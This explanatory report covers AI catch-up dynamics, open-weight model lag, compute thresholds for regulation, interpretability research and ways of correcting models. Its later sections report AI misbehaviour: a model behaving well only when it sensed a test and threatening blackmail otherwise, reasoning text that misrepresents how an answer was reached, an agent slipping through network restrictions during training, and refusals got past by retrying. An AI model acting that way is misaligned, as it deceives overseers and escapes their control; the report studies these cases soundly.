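The double logarithm comes from exponential growth. When compute grows by a constant factor each year, log C rises by a constant amount each year. If the frontier developer's compute grows 12-fold a year and the other developer's grows 3-fold, the frontier developer's log C approaches 2.26 times the other's. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a difference of about 0.82, so the gap on a measure equal to log log C is permanent. Such a measure grows extremely slowly, since squaring compute from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ operations adds only 0.69 to it. Most unbounded measures that people use grow much faster, so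 gaps on them also last.

The gap between the same two models can therefore shrink on one measure and grow on another. Suppose both start with a 1% chance of error per step, errors are independent, and the error rate falls in proportion to the reducible loss in the earlier table. One buyer cares about the success rate on a fixed 100-step task, and another cares about the longest task a model can complete half the time.

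| Years | Success on 100 steps, fixed budget | Success on 100 steps, frontier | Longest task, fixed budget | Longest task, frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% | 69 steps | 69 steps |
| 4 | 60% | 81% | 136 steps | 320 steps |
| 10 | 83% | 98% | 376 steps | 3,180 steps |
| 20 | 97% | almost 100% | 2,040 steps | 146,000 steps |

After 20 years, the buyer with the 100-step task has little reason to pay extra for the frontier model. But the frontier model can complete tasks about 70 times as long, which matters to the buyer who wants to hand over whole projects.

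Using METR's measurements, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that a developer with a fixed budget follows the frontier's path at about 55% of its speed. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every seven months, the fixed-budget developer's doubles about every 13 months. The gap between their time horizons keeps growing, but the gap between their success rates on a four-hour task grows and then shrinks.

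In chess, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so extra compute makes no practical difference against a human. It still matters when engines play each other. In a common rating model, a player with strength a beats one with strength b with probability a/(a + b). Against a human of strength 1, an engine of strength 1,000 wins 99.9% of the time, and an engine of strength 1 million wins 99.9999% of the time. When the two engines play each other, the stronger one wins 99.9% of the time.

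### What could delay or prevent catching up

Many rewards depend on rank. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a lead of a tenth of a point is worth as much as a lead of 20 points. A frontier developer could keep winning such contracts even as the gap in scores narrows. Stock trading and cyber defence are partly like this, because a small advantage over an opponent can decide the result.

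The argument also assumes that better methods reach everyone. A company can keep its methods and data secret, which slows progress for developers with small budgets. Suppose the fixed-budget developer benefits only from cheaper hardware, so its effective compute grows 1.4-fold a year, while the frontier developer's still grows 12-fold. The gap in reducible loss then peaks at 63% of the starting loss after about six years, compared with 29% after about four in the original example. It eventually halves about every 13 years instead of about every four. As long as some progress reaches everyone, bounded measures still converge, but this may take decades.

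Methods that help more at large scale have a similar effect, because they make the frontier developer's effective compute grow faster. Fogelson and colleagues show that this faster growth does not change which measures converge in the long run. It can still widen the gap in the meantime, which is when businesses and governments have to make decisions.

Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data. They attribute convergence to all models approaching the same limit, the patterns in human text. A model that trains on problems it generates has no such fixed limit, so a developer with more compute might keep giving its models new skills.

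The frontier developer, meanwhile, may be unable to keep increasing its spending. Companies can pay for exponential growth in compute only if revenue grows quickly enough, which is why Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a singularly important measure. If buyers decide that existing models are good enough, the difference in compute could shrink.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The best current evidence on catching up comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous estimate was three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as having widened slightly since October 2025.

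Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in computer security. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The longer test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

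GLM-5.2 was also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $46, compared with $85 for either Claude model.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap it measured narrowed while the one Epoch AI measured widened slightly. The two organizations tested different abilities over different periods, and AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also have no active defenders.

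A later test suggests the narrowing may not last. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. AISI had warned that its earlier result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large gains that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had shown in April 2026.

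A lag in months measures how long ago a closed model reached the same level, not how far ahead the best closed model is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51. That matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. Epoch AI's figures show a similar difference. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the 8-point gap represents almost seven months of progress, but the lag is four months. The two measures can differ because the best models' scores rise in jumps.

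The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photos. Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are, since developers can train on similar questions. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may not reflect the models themselves, because private testers often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and some of those companies may run them badly.

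None of these figures tests the meek-models argument directly, because the developers of leading open-weight models do not have small budgets. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, about 19 times as many as for GPT-3. At the prices and speeds in DeepSeek's report on V3, $1,000 buys about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a ten-thousandth of the Kimi K2.5 total. The lag shows that several well-funded companies can stay within months of the frontier, but a university department or a small firm could not do the same by training a model from scratch.

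There is better evidence that well-funded followers need less compute than the leader. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, close to GPT-5's 150. It used about a ninth to a twelfth of GPT-5's training compute, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is right. Moonshot may also have saved effort by training on the answers of closed models, as American companies allege. If so, some of its progress depends on the companies it competes with.

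### When a supplier withdraws a model

Customers who use a closed model depend on its developer to keep selling it to them. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular coding tool that SpaceX had bought two weeks earlier. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, which it said was the longest notice its contract provided for. It said that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service.

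Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that OpenAI said it would not give Cursor any new models in the meantime. It also reports that Musk admitted in court that his AI company, xAI, trained its models on OpenAI's output.

The immediate damage to Cursor looked limited. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, and Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that developers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor or reach the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. Truell said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" for its business.

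Cursor could absorb the loss because it already offered models from several companies. A business that had built its product around one model would have had about 11 weeks to replace it. Changing the model's name in the software takes minutes, but the business would also have had to rewrite prompts, repeat its tests and find out which tasks the replacement does worse. If it had paid to fine-tune the closed model, it would have lost the fine-tuning too, because it never had the parameters.

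Developers also restrict access to models because of what the models can do. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers. There are good reasons for such a limit, but it means OpenAI decides which security firms can defend their clients with its strongest tools.

### What a downloaded model changes

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a user who has already downloaded it. According to AISI, the user can also run the model privately, adapt it to a specific task and pay only for computing. The model stays the same until the user changes it, so a hospital that has tested a model on its own records can still rely on that test next year.

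Users who run an open-weight model themselves take on work that a supplier would otherwise do. They have to run the machines, fix security problems in the surrounding software, and add filters for harmful requests. The model's knowledge also goes out of date. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many users rent access to open-weight models from a hosting company instead. They still depend on a supplier, but they can move the same model to another supplier.

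Users who download a model still depend on its developer to release the next one. Moonshot or Mistral could keep its next model closed, and few of its users could afford to train a replacement. Small task-targeted systems reduce this dependence most when an existing open-weight model is good enough. A company that has fine-tuned one to sort invoices can keep using it for years, whatever the original developer does, but a company selling advanced coding agents that kept using an old model would soon lose customers to competitors with newer ones.

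### Whether scale concentrates control

Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) that the pursuit of scale gives a few companies too much influence over AI research and how society uses the results. They also argued that it draws attention away from uses in areas such as health and education, and that compute demands grow faster than performance. Larger models do not always perform better, they said, and many worthwhile problems do not need them.

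The success of small models at predicting weather and protein structure supports their claim about which problems need scale. Their concern about research priorities is also plausible, because a university that cannot afford large training runs can't easily test ideas that matter only in such runs.

Using smaller models will not by itself remove the advantage of large developers. If the gain from a method grows with compute, as experiments comparing transformers with LSTMs suggest, a company with more compute benefits more from the same published idea. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a firm or country is unlikely to stay in the lead without better access to compute. That conclusion depends on uncertain compute estimates, but no developer with a small budget has trained a model near the top of the general rankings.

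Concentration can also differ between building models and using them. A handful of companies may train the most capable models while thousands of others fine-tune, host and sell older ones. Fogelson and colleagues expect power to be concentrated in fields where extra capability always helps and spread more widely in fields where a certain level of capability is enough.

### Using training compute to decide which models to regulate

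Governments have tried to identify risky models by the compute used to train them. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

Hooker argued in 2024 that such thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. Neither government had explained why it chose its number, and no model in use at the time exceeded the American threshold. Researchers cannot reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, so they cannot say where a threshold should go. Two models with the same training compute can also pose very different risks if only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests.

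She also described several ways in which the count can mislead:

- Training compute leaves out improvements made at the time of use, such as longer reasoning or access to a search engine. Hooker cites an estimate of 5-fold to 20-fold gains from such techniques.
- A product may combine several models that each fall below the threshold. The rules did not say whether to add their compute together.
- Developers often continue training someone else's model, which makes the total hard to track.
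- Different fields need different amounts of compute. The US order set a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and one such model had already exceeded it six-fold without appearing clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

Whether a mixture-of-experts model exceeds the EU threshold can depend on which parameters are counted. If only active parameters count, DeepSeek-V3 used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. If all parameters count, the figure is about 6 × 10²⁵, well above it. Hooker recommends including every expert because the model's performance depends on all of them, but this counts operations that never took place.

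Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 as a first filter. They accept that compute is an imperfect guide to risk and should not by itself determine what a developer must do. But an outsider can check it, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas benchmark results require a trained model. In their proposal, a model that crosses the threshold is examined more closely, and the results help determine any further requirements.

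This answers part of Hooker's case. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer loses some time on tests. The answer is weaker when a capable model stays below the threshold and nobody examines it. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 126 on its index, while Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ and scored 148. A threshold of 10²⁵ therefore covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, even though Kimi K2.5 scored higher. The EU law partly allows for this by letting the European Commission designate models below the threshold.

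Hooker proposed replacing the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts each year to cover the top percentage of new models, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. An adjustable threshold would help a regulator with a small staff focus on the most advanced models, but it would not suit dangers tied to a fixed level of ability. If a certain level of ability can help someone make a biological weapon, it remains dangerous after most new models have passed it. To keep catching such models while methods improve 3-fold a year, a compute threshold would have to fall 3-fold a year. A threshold of 10²⁵ would drop to about 3.7 × 10²³ after three years, close to GPT-3's training compute, and would cover far more developers.

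### When dangerous abilities spread

The measure also matters for dangerous abilities. Some harms become possible once a model reaches a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Fogelson and colleagues expect developers with small budgets to gain these abilities eventually, even if only frontier companies have them today. Other harms depend on speed, the number of targets, or the strength of the defenders, so the most advanced model may keep its advantage.

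The same distinction applies to export controls on chips. The controls delay a country that needs only to reach a fixed level of ability, but for as long as they work, they can hold back one that needs to match a rival that keeps improving.

Gundlach and colleagues call the period before an ability spreads a "governance window", when regulators can concentrate on a few organizations and those organizations can learn how to make the technology safe. They also warn that a small group could use the same period to accumulate power.

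The length of the window depends heavily on how the ability spreads. If a dangerous ability first appears in a $100 million training run, and effective compute per dollar triples each year, the cost of training a model with that ability would take more than ten years to fall to $1,000. But based on the measured lags, another company could release an open-weight model with the same ability within four to seven months, and anyone with suitable hardware could then use it immediately. In the short term, decisions by the few companies able to train such models may therefore matter more for safety than the falling cost of training.

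A company that runs a closed model can monitor requests, block users and change its safeguards. AISI notes that developers permanently lose these options once they release a model's parameters, because users can remove the safeguards and share copies. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals just by retrying.

AISI suggests that defenders use the months before an open-weight release to prepare, for example by using the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws. This works only for defenders who have access to those models. It also works better for software that a company can update overnight than for old equipment in a hospital or power station.

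Whether wide access to capable models makes the world more dangerous depends partly on how harm occurs. If one badly behaved system can cause a catastrophe, the least safe model matters most, and each new developer adds to the risk. If many well-behaved systems can detect and stop an attack, the average safety of models matters more, and giving more defenders capable models could help.

Supervision becomes harder in either case, because a regulator that can inspect five companies cannot inspect everyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that governments may need much greater monitoring capacity, or may have to regulate data, algorithms and research breakthroughs instead of compute alone. Restricting the publication of new methods would slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but also the shared progress that lets small developers catch up in harmless ones.

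## How far people can understand large and small models

A regulator who gains access to a model still has to work out what it will do and why. Whether this is easier with a small model, as people often assume, depends on what makes the model hard to understand.

### Three sources of opacity

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, uses "black box" for two kinds of model: those too complicated for anyone to follow, and those whose owners keep them secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, was writing mainly about programs that make one kind of prediction. General models add another difficulty, so a model can be opaque for three reasons:

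- Its internal calculations are hard to read. Training sets the parameters, and nothing labels what each one does.
- Its developer withholds the parameters, the training data or the methods.
- People use it for so many purposes that nobody can test them all.

A small model is not necessarily easier to inspect than a large one. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, takes about 130 inputs, so it is tiny next to a language model. But defendants cannot check its formula because it is proprietary, while anyone with enough hardware can examine all 1.05 trillion parameters of Mistral Large 4.

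Secrecy also makes disputes hard to settle. The news organization ProPublica built a simple model that used race to approximate COMPAS's predictions, then accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Publishing the formula would show whether race is an input, although people could still disagree about whether the results are fair.

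Researchers need a model's parameters to study its internal calculations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for doing this with open-weight models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind, replicated and extended the circuit tracing method. Outsiders cannot use these tools on Claude or GPT-6 Astra because the developers keep the parameters private.

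Breadth causes trouble even with full access. A model that recognizes 50,000 different tokens could receive about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of just ten tokens.

### Finding features and tracing circuits

A neural network is made of neurons, each of which produces a number. Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so looking at them one by one reveals little. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them.

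Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tried to untangle the concepts by training a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. They trained it to minimize this loss:

Loss = (original output − imitated output)² + λ × (penalty for active units)

The first term makes the imitation accurate, and the second keeps most of the new units at zero, which encourages each one to represent a single recognizable thing. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers call the new units features and the model that contains them a replacement model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, they used 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. They labelled each feature by looking at the passages that activated it most strongly.

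The next step is to trace how features affect one another on a particular prompt. The strength of a connection is the activity of the first feature multiplied by the weight that links it to the second. A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes those that have little effect on the answer. The remaining connected features form a circuit, a set of features that together produce a behaviour.

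Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give a simple example. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The circuit has three main steps:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital city.
3. The Texas and capital-city features together activate features that favour "Austin".

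A weaker direct path also ran from Dallas to Austin, so a memorized association may have helped.

This circuit describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so Claude seems to work out the state first.

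### How much of a model these methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it revealed only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The researchers chose the prompts, so the figure doesn't measure how much of Claude's everyday behaviour people can explain.

The replacement models are far from exact copies. Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement for a small 18-layer research model on passages where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement chose the same token half the time. When they studied a single prompt, they added corrections that made the two models' outputs match, but nobody can interpret the corrections. The method also takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, so it can show that information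 moved from one word to another, but not why.

The work is also slow. An experienced researcher usually needs one or two hours to get the overall picture for one prompt, and longer to verify it. Even without verification, 10,000 prompts would take one person five to ten working years. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing dangerous in a model with their methods would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

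### Reading the words a model is ready to use

A newer method looks for something more limited. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a small change at one layer of Claude would affect the words it produced then or later. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers, J, for each layer. Apart from some rescaling, the method then works like this:

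Word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the model's internal state at that layer, J converts the state into the form used at the last layer, and W turns it into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens show what the model is ready to write about, even if it never does. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt that asked for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". The word "spider" appeared in the readout partway through the calculation, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

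About 25 of these word patterns were typically active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in Claude's internal activity. Yet when Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active patterns, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, though it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

The lens can also reveal things that a behavioural test would miss. In one staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive but never did. The lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before Claude had written anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, Claude threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on signs that the situation was a test.

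The method can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate to each other. Some readouts make no sense, and the first third of the layers produces almost nothing readable. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model, but most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

### Whether smaller models are easier to read

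Anthropic's results are mixed. The replacement model's error was 11.5% for the 18-layer research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though the researchers used three times as many features for Haiku. That suggests a more capable model is harder to describe. But Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku used the same features across languages more often than a smaller model did. One description can then cover several languages, so some parts of a larger model may be easier to explain.

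A more direct test changes how densely a network is connected. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they zeroed all but the largest weights (the parameters that connect one unit to another). In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks and removed units until only those needed for each task remained. These remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss. For example, the circuit for closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another distinguished single marks from double ones, and an attention component copied the type to the end of the text.

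Another circuit counted nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a plausible label for a neuron would be.

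Gao and colleagues also made their models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. The wider models had lower loss and simpler circuits, so adding parameters made them more capable and easier to understand. Dense connections seem to be a bigger obstacle to understanding a model than the number of parameters.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3. If the same ratio held at that level, training one would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The researchers have also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and do not expect to train a frontier model this way.

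Researchers have suggested using sparse models to study dense ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and learned how to translate between their internal states. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense model more likely to choose the other type.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether people could understand single weights. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, for example that they were near verbs of speech like "shouted". The rule counted only if it accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect and held up on new text.

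| Model | Weights set to zero | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python code | About 99% | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | About 98% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | None | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on varied text | None | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and a training set. Pythia-70m has only 70 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth as many as GPT-3, but almost none of its individual weights had a reliable description. Researchers can still partly understand dense models by finding features spread across many weights. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the test.

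### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to grant someone bail, developers should build models that people can understand directly, rather than explain black-box models afterwards. Such an explanation cannot match the model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it matches the model's decisions 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the person affected cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

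Rudin says readable models are often as accurate as less readable ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of people's ages and past offences. Researchers found that three if-then rules, based mainly on age and criminal history, predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. One such rule might predict an arrest for anyone with more than three past offences. A defendant can check that rule and point out a mistake in the record.

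Simple models also reduce the chance of clerical errors because they need fewer inputs. If a clerk has a 1% chance of mistyping each of COMPAS's 130 inputs, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

Understanding a model can also help people make it more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, using records that went back to the 1890s. Different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Understanding the results helped the team find errors in the records and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

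*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar case with an example from the 2018 California wildfires. It reports that Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a proprietary model from an outside company. Rudin notes that machine-learning models of pollution have rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe.

Rudin's argument is weaker for images and text, because a single pixel or letter means little without its surroundings, whereas an age means the same thing in every row of a table. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy, but accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images. Weight-sparse transformers are a recent attempt at something similar for language, but they need extra compute, a kind of trade-off that Rudin did not find with tables.

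A developer can sometimes combine the two approaches. An insurer might use a language model to extract dates and amounts from a letter, then apply written rules to decide the claim. People could check each step of the decision, but they would still need to check that the model had extracted the facts correctly.

### What a narrow task makes it possible to test

A small model can still be hard to understand. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, which would fill 14,000 pages at 500 per page, and reading them would not show how the model solves a Sudoku.

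People can still learn a lot about what the model does by testing it. Jolicoeur-Martineau tested it on 423,000 Sudoku puzzles, enough to estimate its success rate on similar puzzles to within about 0.1 percentage points. The result doesn't explain the failures, but a user can easily check a completed Sudoku and throw away a wrong answer.

The same reasoning applies to any task with a steady supply of typical cases. If a system passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. After 3,000 successes in a row, for example, the failure rate is probably below one in a thousand. This holds only if the tests resemble the cases the system will handle in use, which is much easier to arrange for Sudoku than for a general assistant.

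The range of inputs a model accepts affects how hard it is to test more than its size does. A company could put a very large model behind a form that accepts only two whole numbers from 0 to 99, then test all 10,000 sums. A small language model that answers customers' emails is much harder to test, because a customer can write anything. The 8-billion-parameter models that Dennis and colleagues trained to follow insurance procedures are also hard to test for this reason, even though their task is narrow.

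A narrow question also makes a model's internal calculations easier to understand. Ameisen and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some features estimated the rough size of the answer, while others worked out its last digit, such as a 5 when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Across all kinds of text, the connections between features were often hard to interpret because unrelated ones interfered. When the researchers kept only the features active on these sums, most connections made sense.

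### Written reasoning as evidence

The steps that reasoning models write out are another source of evidence. Anyone with access to the text can read it without special tools, and a company can use a second model to search it for signs of trouble. Small models distilled from R1 also write out their reasoning, but learning to copy R1's text does not guarantee that their own calculations follow the written steps.

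There is some evidence that models use their written steps to reach an answer. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active word patterns from Claude, its score on arithmetic word problems fell much less when it could write out its working than when it could not. The researchers suggest that the text held intermediate results that Claude would otherwise have had to keep internally.

But written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude started from a target answer and worked backwards, inventing an intermediate number that would lead to it. Someone who read only the text would have thought Claude had worked forwards to the answer.

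Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) said that this kind of monitoring was less dependable for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. OpenAI also said that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its limits, but the less dependable monitoring makes that claim harder to verify.

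Making models more efficient could also make them harder to understand. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token, much as small recursive models do (Fortune, 2026). The extra calculation does not appear in the text. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping written reasoning readable.

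## How models are corrected when they are wrong

A developer can often correct a model without knowing how its internal calculations went wrong. Suppose an insurer finds that its model approves claims for flood damage, which its policies exclude. It has six options:

- Retrain the model from scratch on changed data, leaving out the old files that taught it the mistake. This takes the original training data and enough compute to repeat the whole run.
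- Fine-tune the model on flood claims with the right decisions. This takes access to the parameters, or a supplier that sells fine-tuning as a service.
- Edit the stored fact by changing a few chosen parameters. Someone first has to find where the model stores it.
- Remove knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. This suits dangerous knowledge better than a mistake about floods.
- Restrict inputs and outputs, for example by sending every claim that mentions water to a person. This takes only control of the surrounding software.
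- Replace the model with a better one.

The table gives rough estimates for each.

| Correction | Small task model | Frontier model | Who can do it | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | Hours to days | Months, and millions of dollars or more | The developer | Repeat every test, because every parameter has changed |
| Fine-tune | Minutes to hours, often under $200 | Days to weeks, mostly for testing | Anyone with the parameters, or a customer of a fine-tuning service | Test the task and unrelated behaviour |
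| Edit a fact | Minutes | Minutes per fact | Anyone with the parameters | Ask about the fact, its consequences and unrelated facts |
| Remove knowledge | Hours | Days | Anyone with the parameters | Try to bring the knowledge back by further training |
| Restrict inputs and outputs | Hours to days | Hours to days | Whoever runs the system | Try to get around the restriction |
| Replace the model | Days to weeks of testing | Months for the developer, days to weeks for a customer | Anyone with an alternative | Run both models on the same cases |

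Retraining from scratch is quick only for a purpose-built model. A company that fine-tunes one of Alibaba's Qwen models can repeat its own part of the training in under an hour, as Dennis and colleagues did. But it cannot remove something the model learned in pretraining, because it lacks Alibaba's data and compute.

Developers can quickly add restrictions to a model of any size, but the fault stays in the model, and any gap in the restrictions can expose it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an OpenAI agent that should have been offline during training on 20 September 2026 but got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A narrow system is easier to restrict. If the software around an invoice-sorter accepts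 only ten category names, the model's worst possible error is choosing the wrong category.

### Editing a stored fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated one feed-forward layer of a language model as a lookup table and changed one entry. For example, they could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit is:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

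- W is the layer's table of weights before the edit, and W′ is the table afterwards.
- k is the layer's input when the model reads "Eiffel Tower".
- v is an output that leads the model to answer "Rome".
- C records which inputs are common in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs those as little as possible.

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the layer now stores the new association. The rest of the model's knowledge does not adjust to match. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested about 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. A model that learns that a boy is Johnny Depp's son, for instance, should also be able to name the boy's sister. Edited models often failed such questions. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the methods that changed parameters.

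Edits can also damage the model. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that models given one edit after another lost earlier edits and got worse at other tasks, at first gradually and then abruptly. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that a single edit can sometimes ruin a model. Newer methods reduce the damage by limiting each edit to changes that barely affect a sample of other facts. Still, facts that change often, such as prices, are easier to correct in a database.

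### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning methods often hide knowledge without erasing it. Deeb and Roger (2024) applied several of these methods, then fine-tuned the models on some of the removed facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other removed facts, which can't be inferred from the fine-tuning data. This weakness matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and fine-tune them.

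O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried keeping the knowledge out from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filter had two stages:

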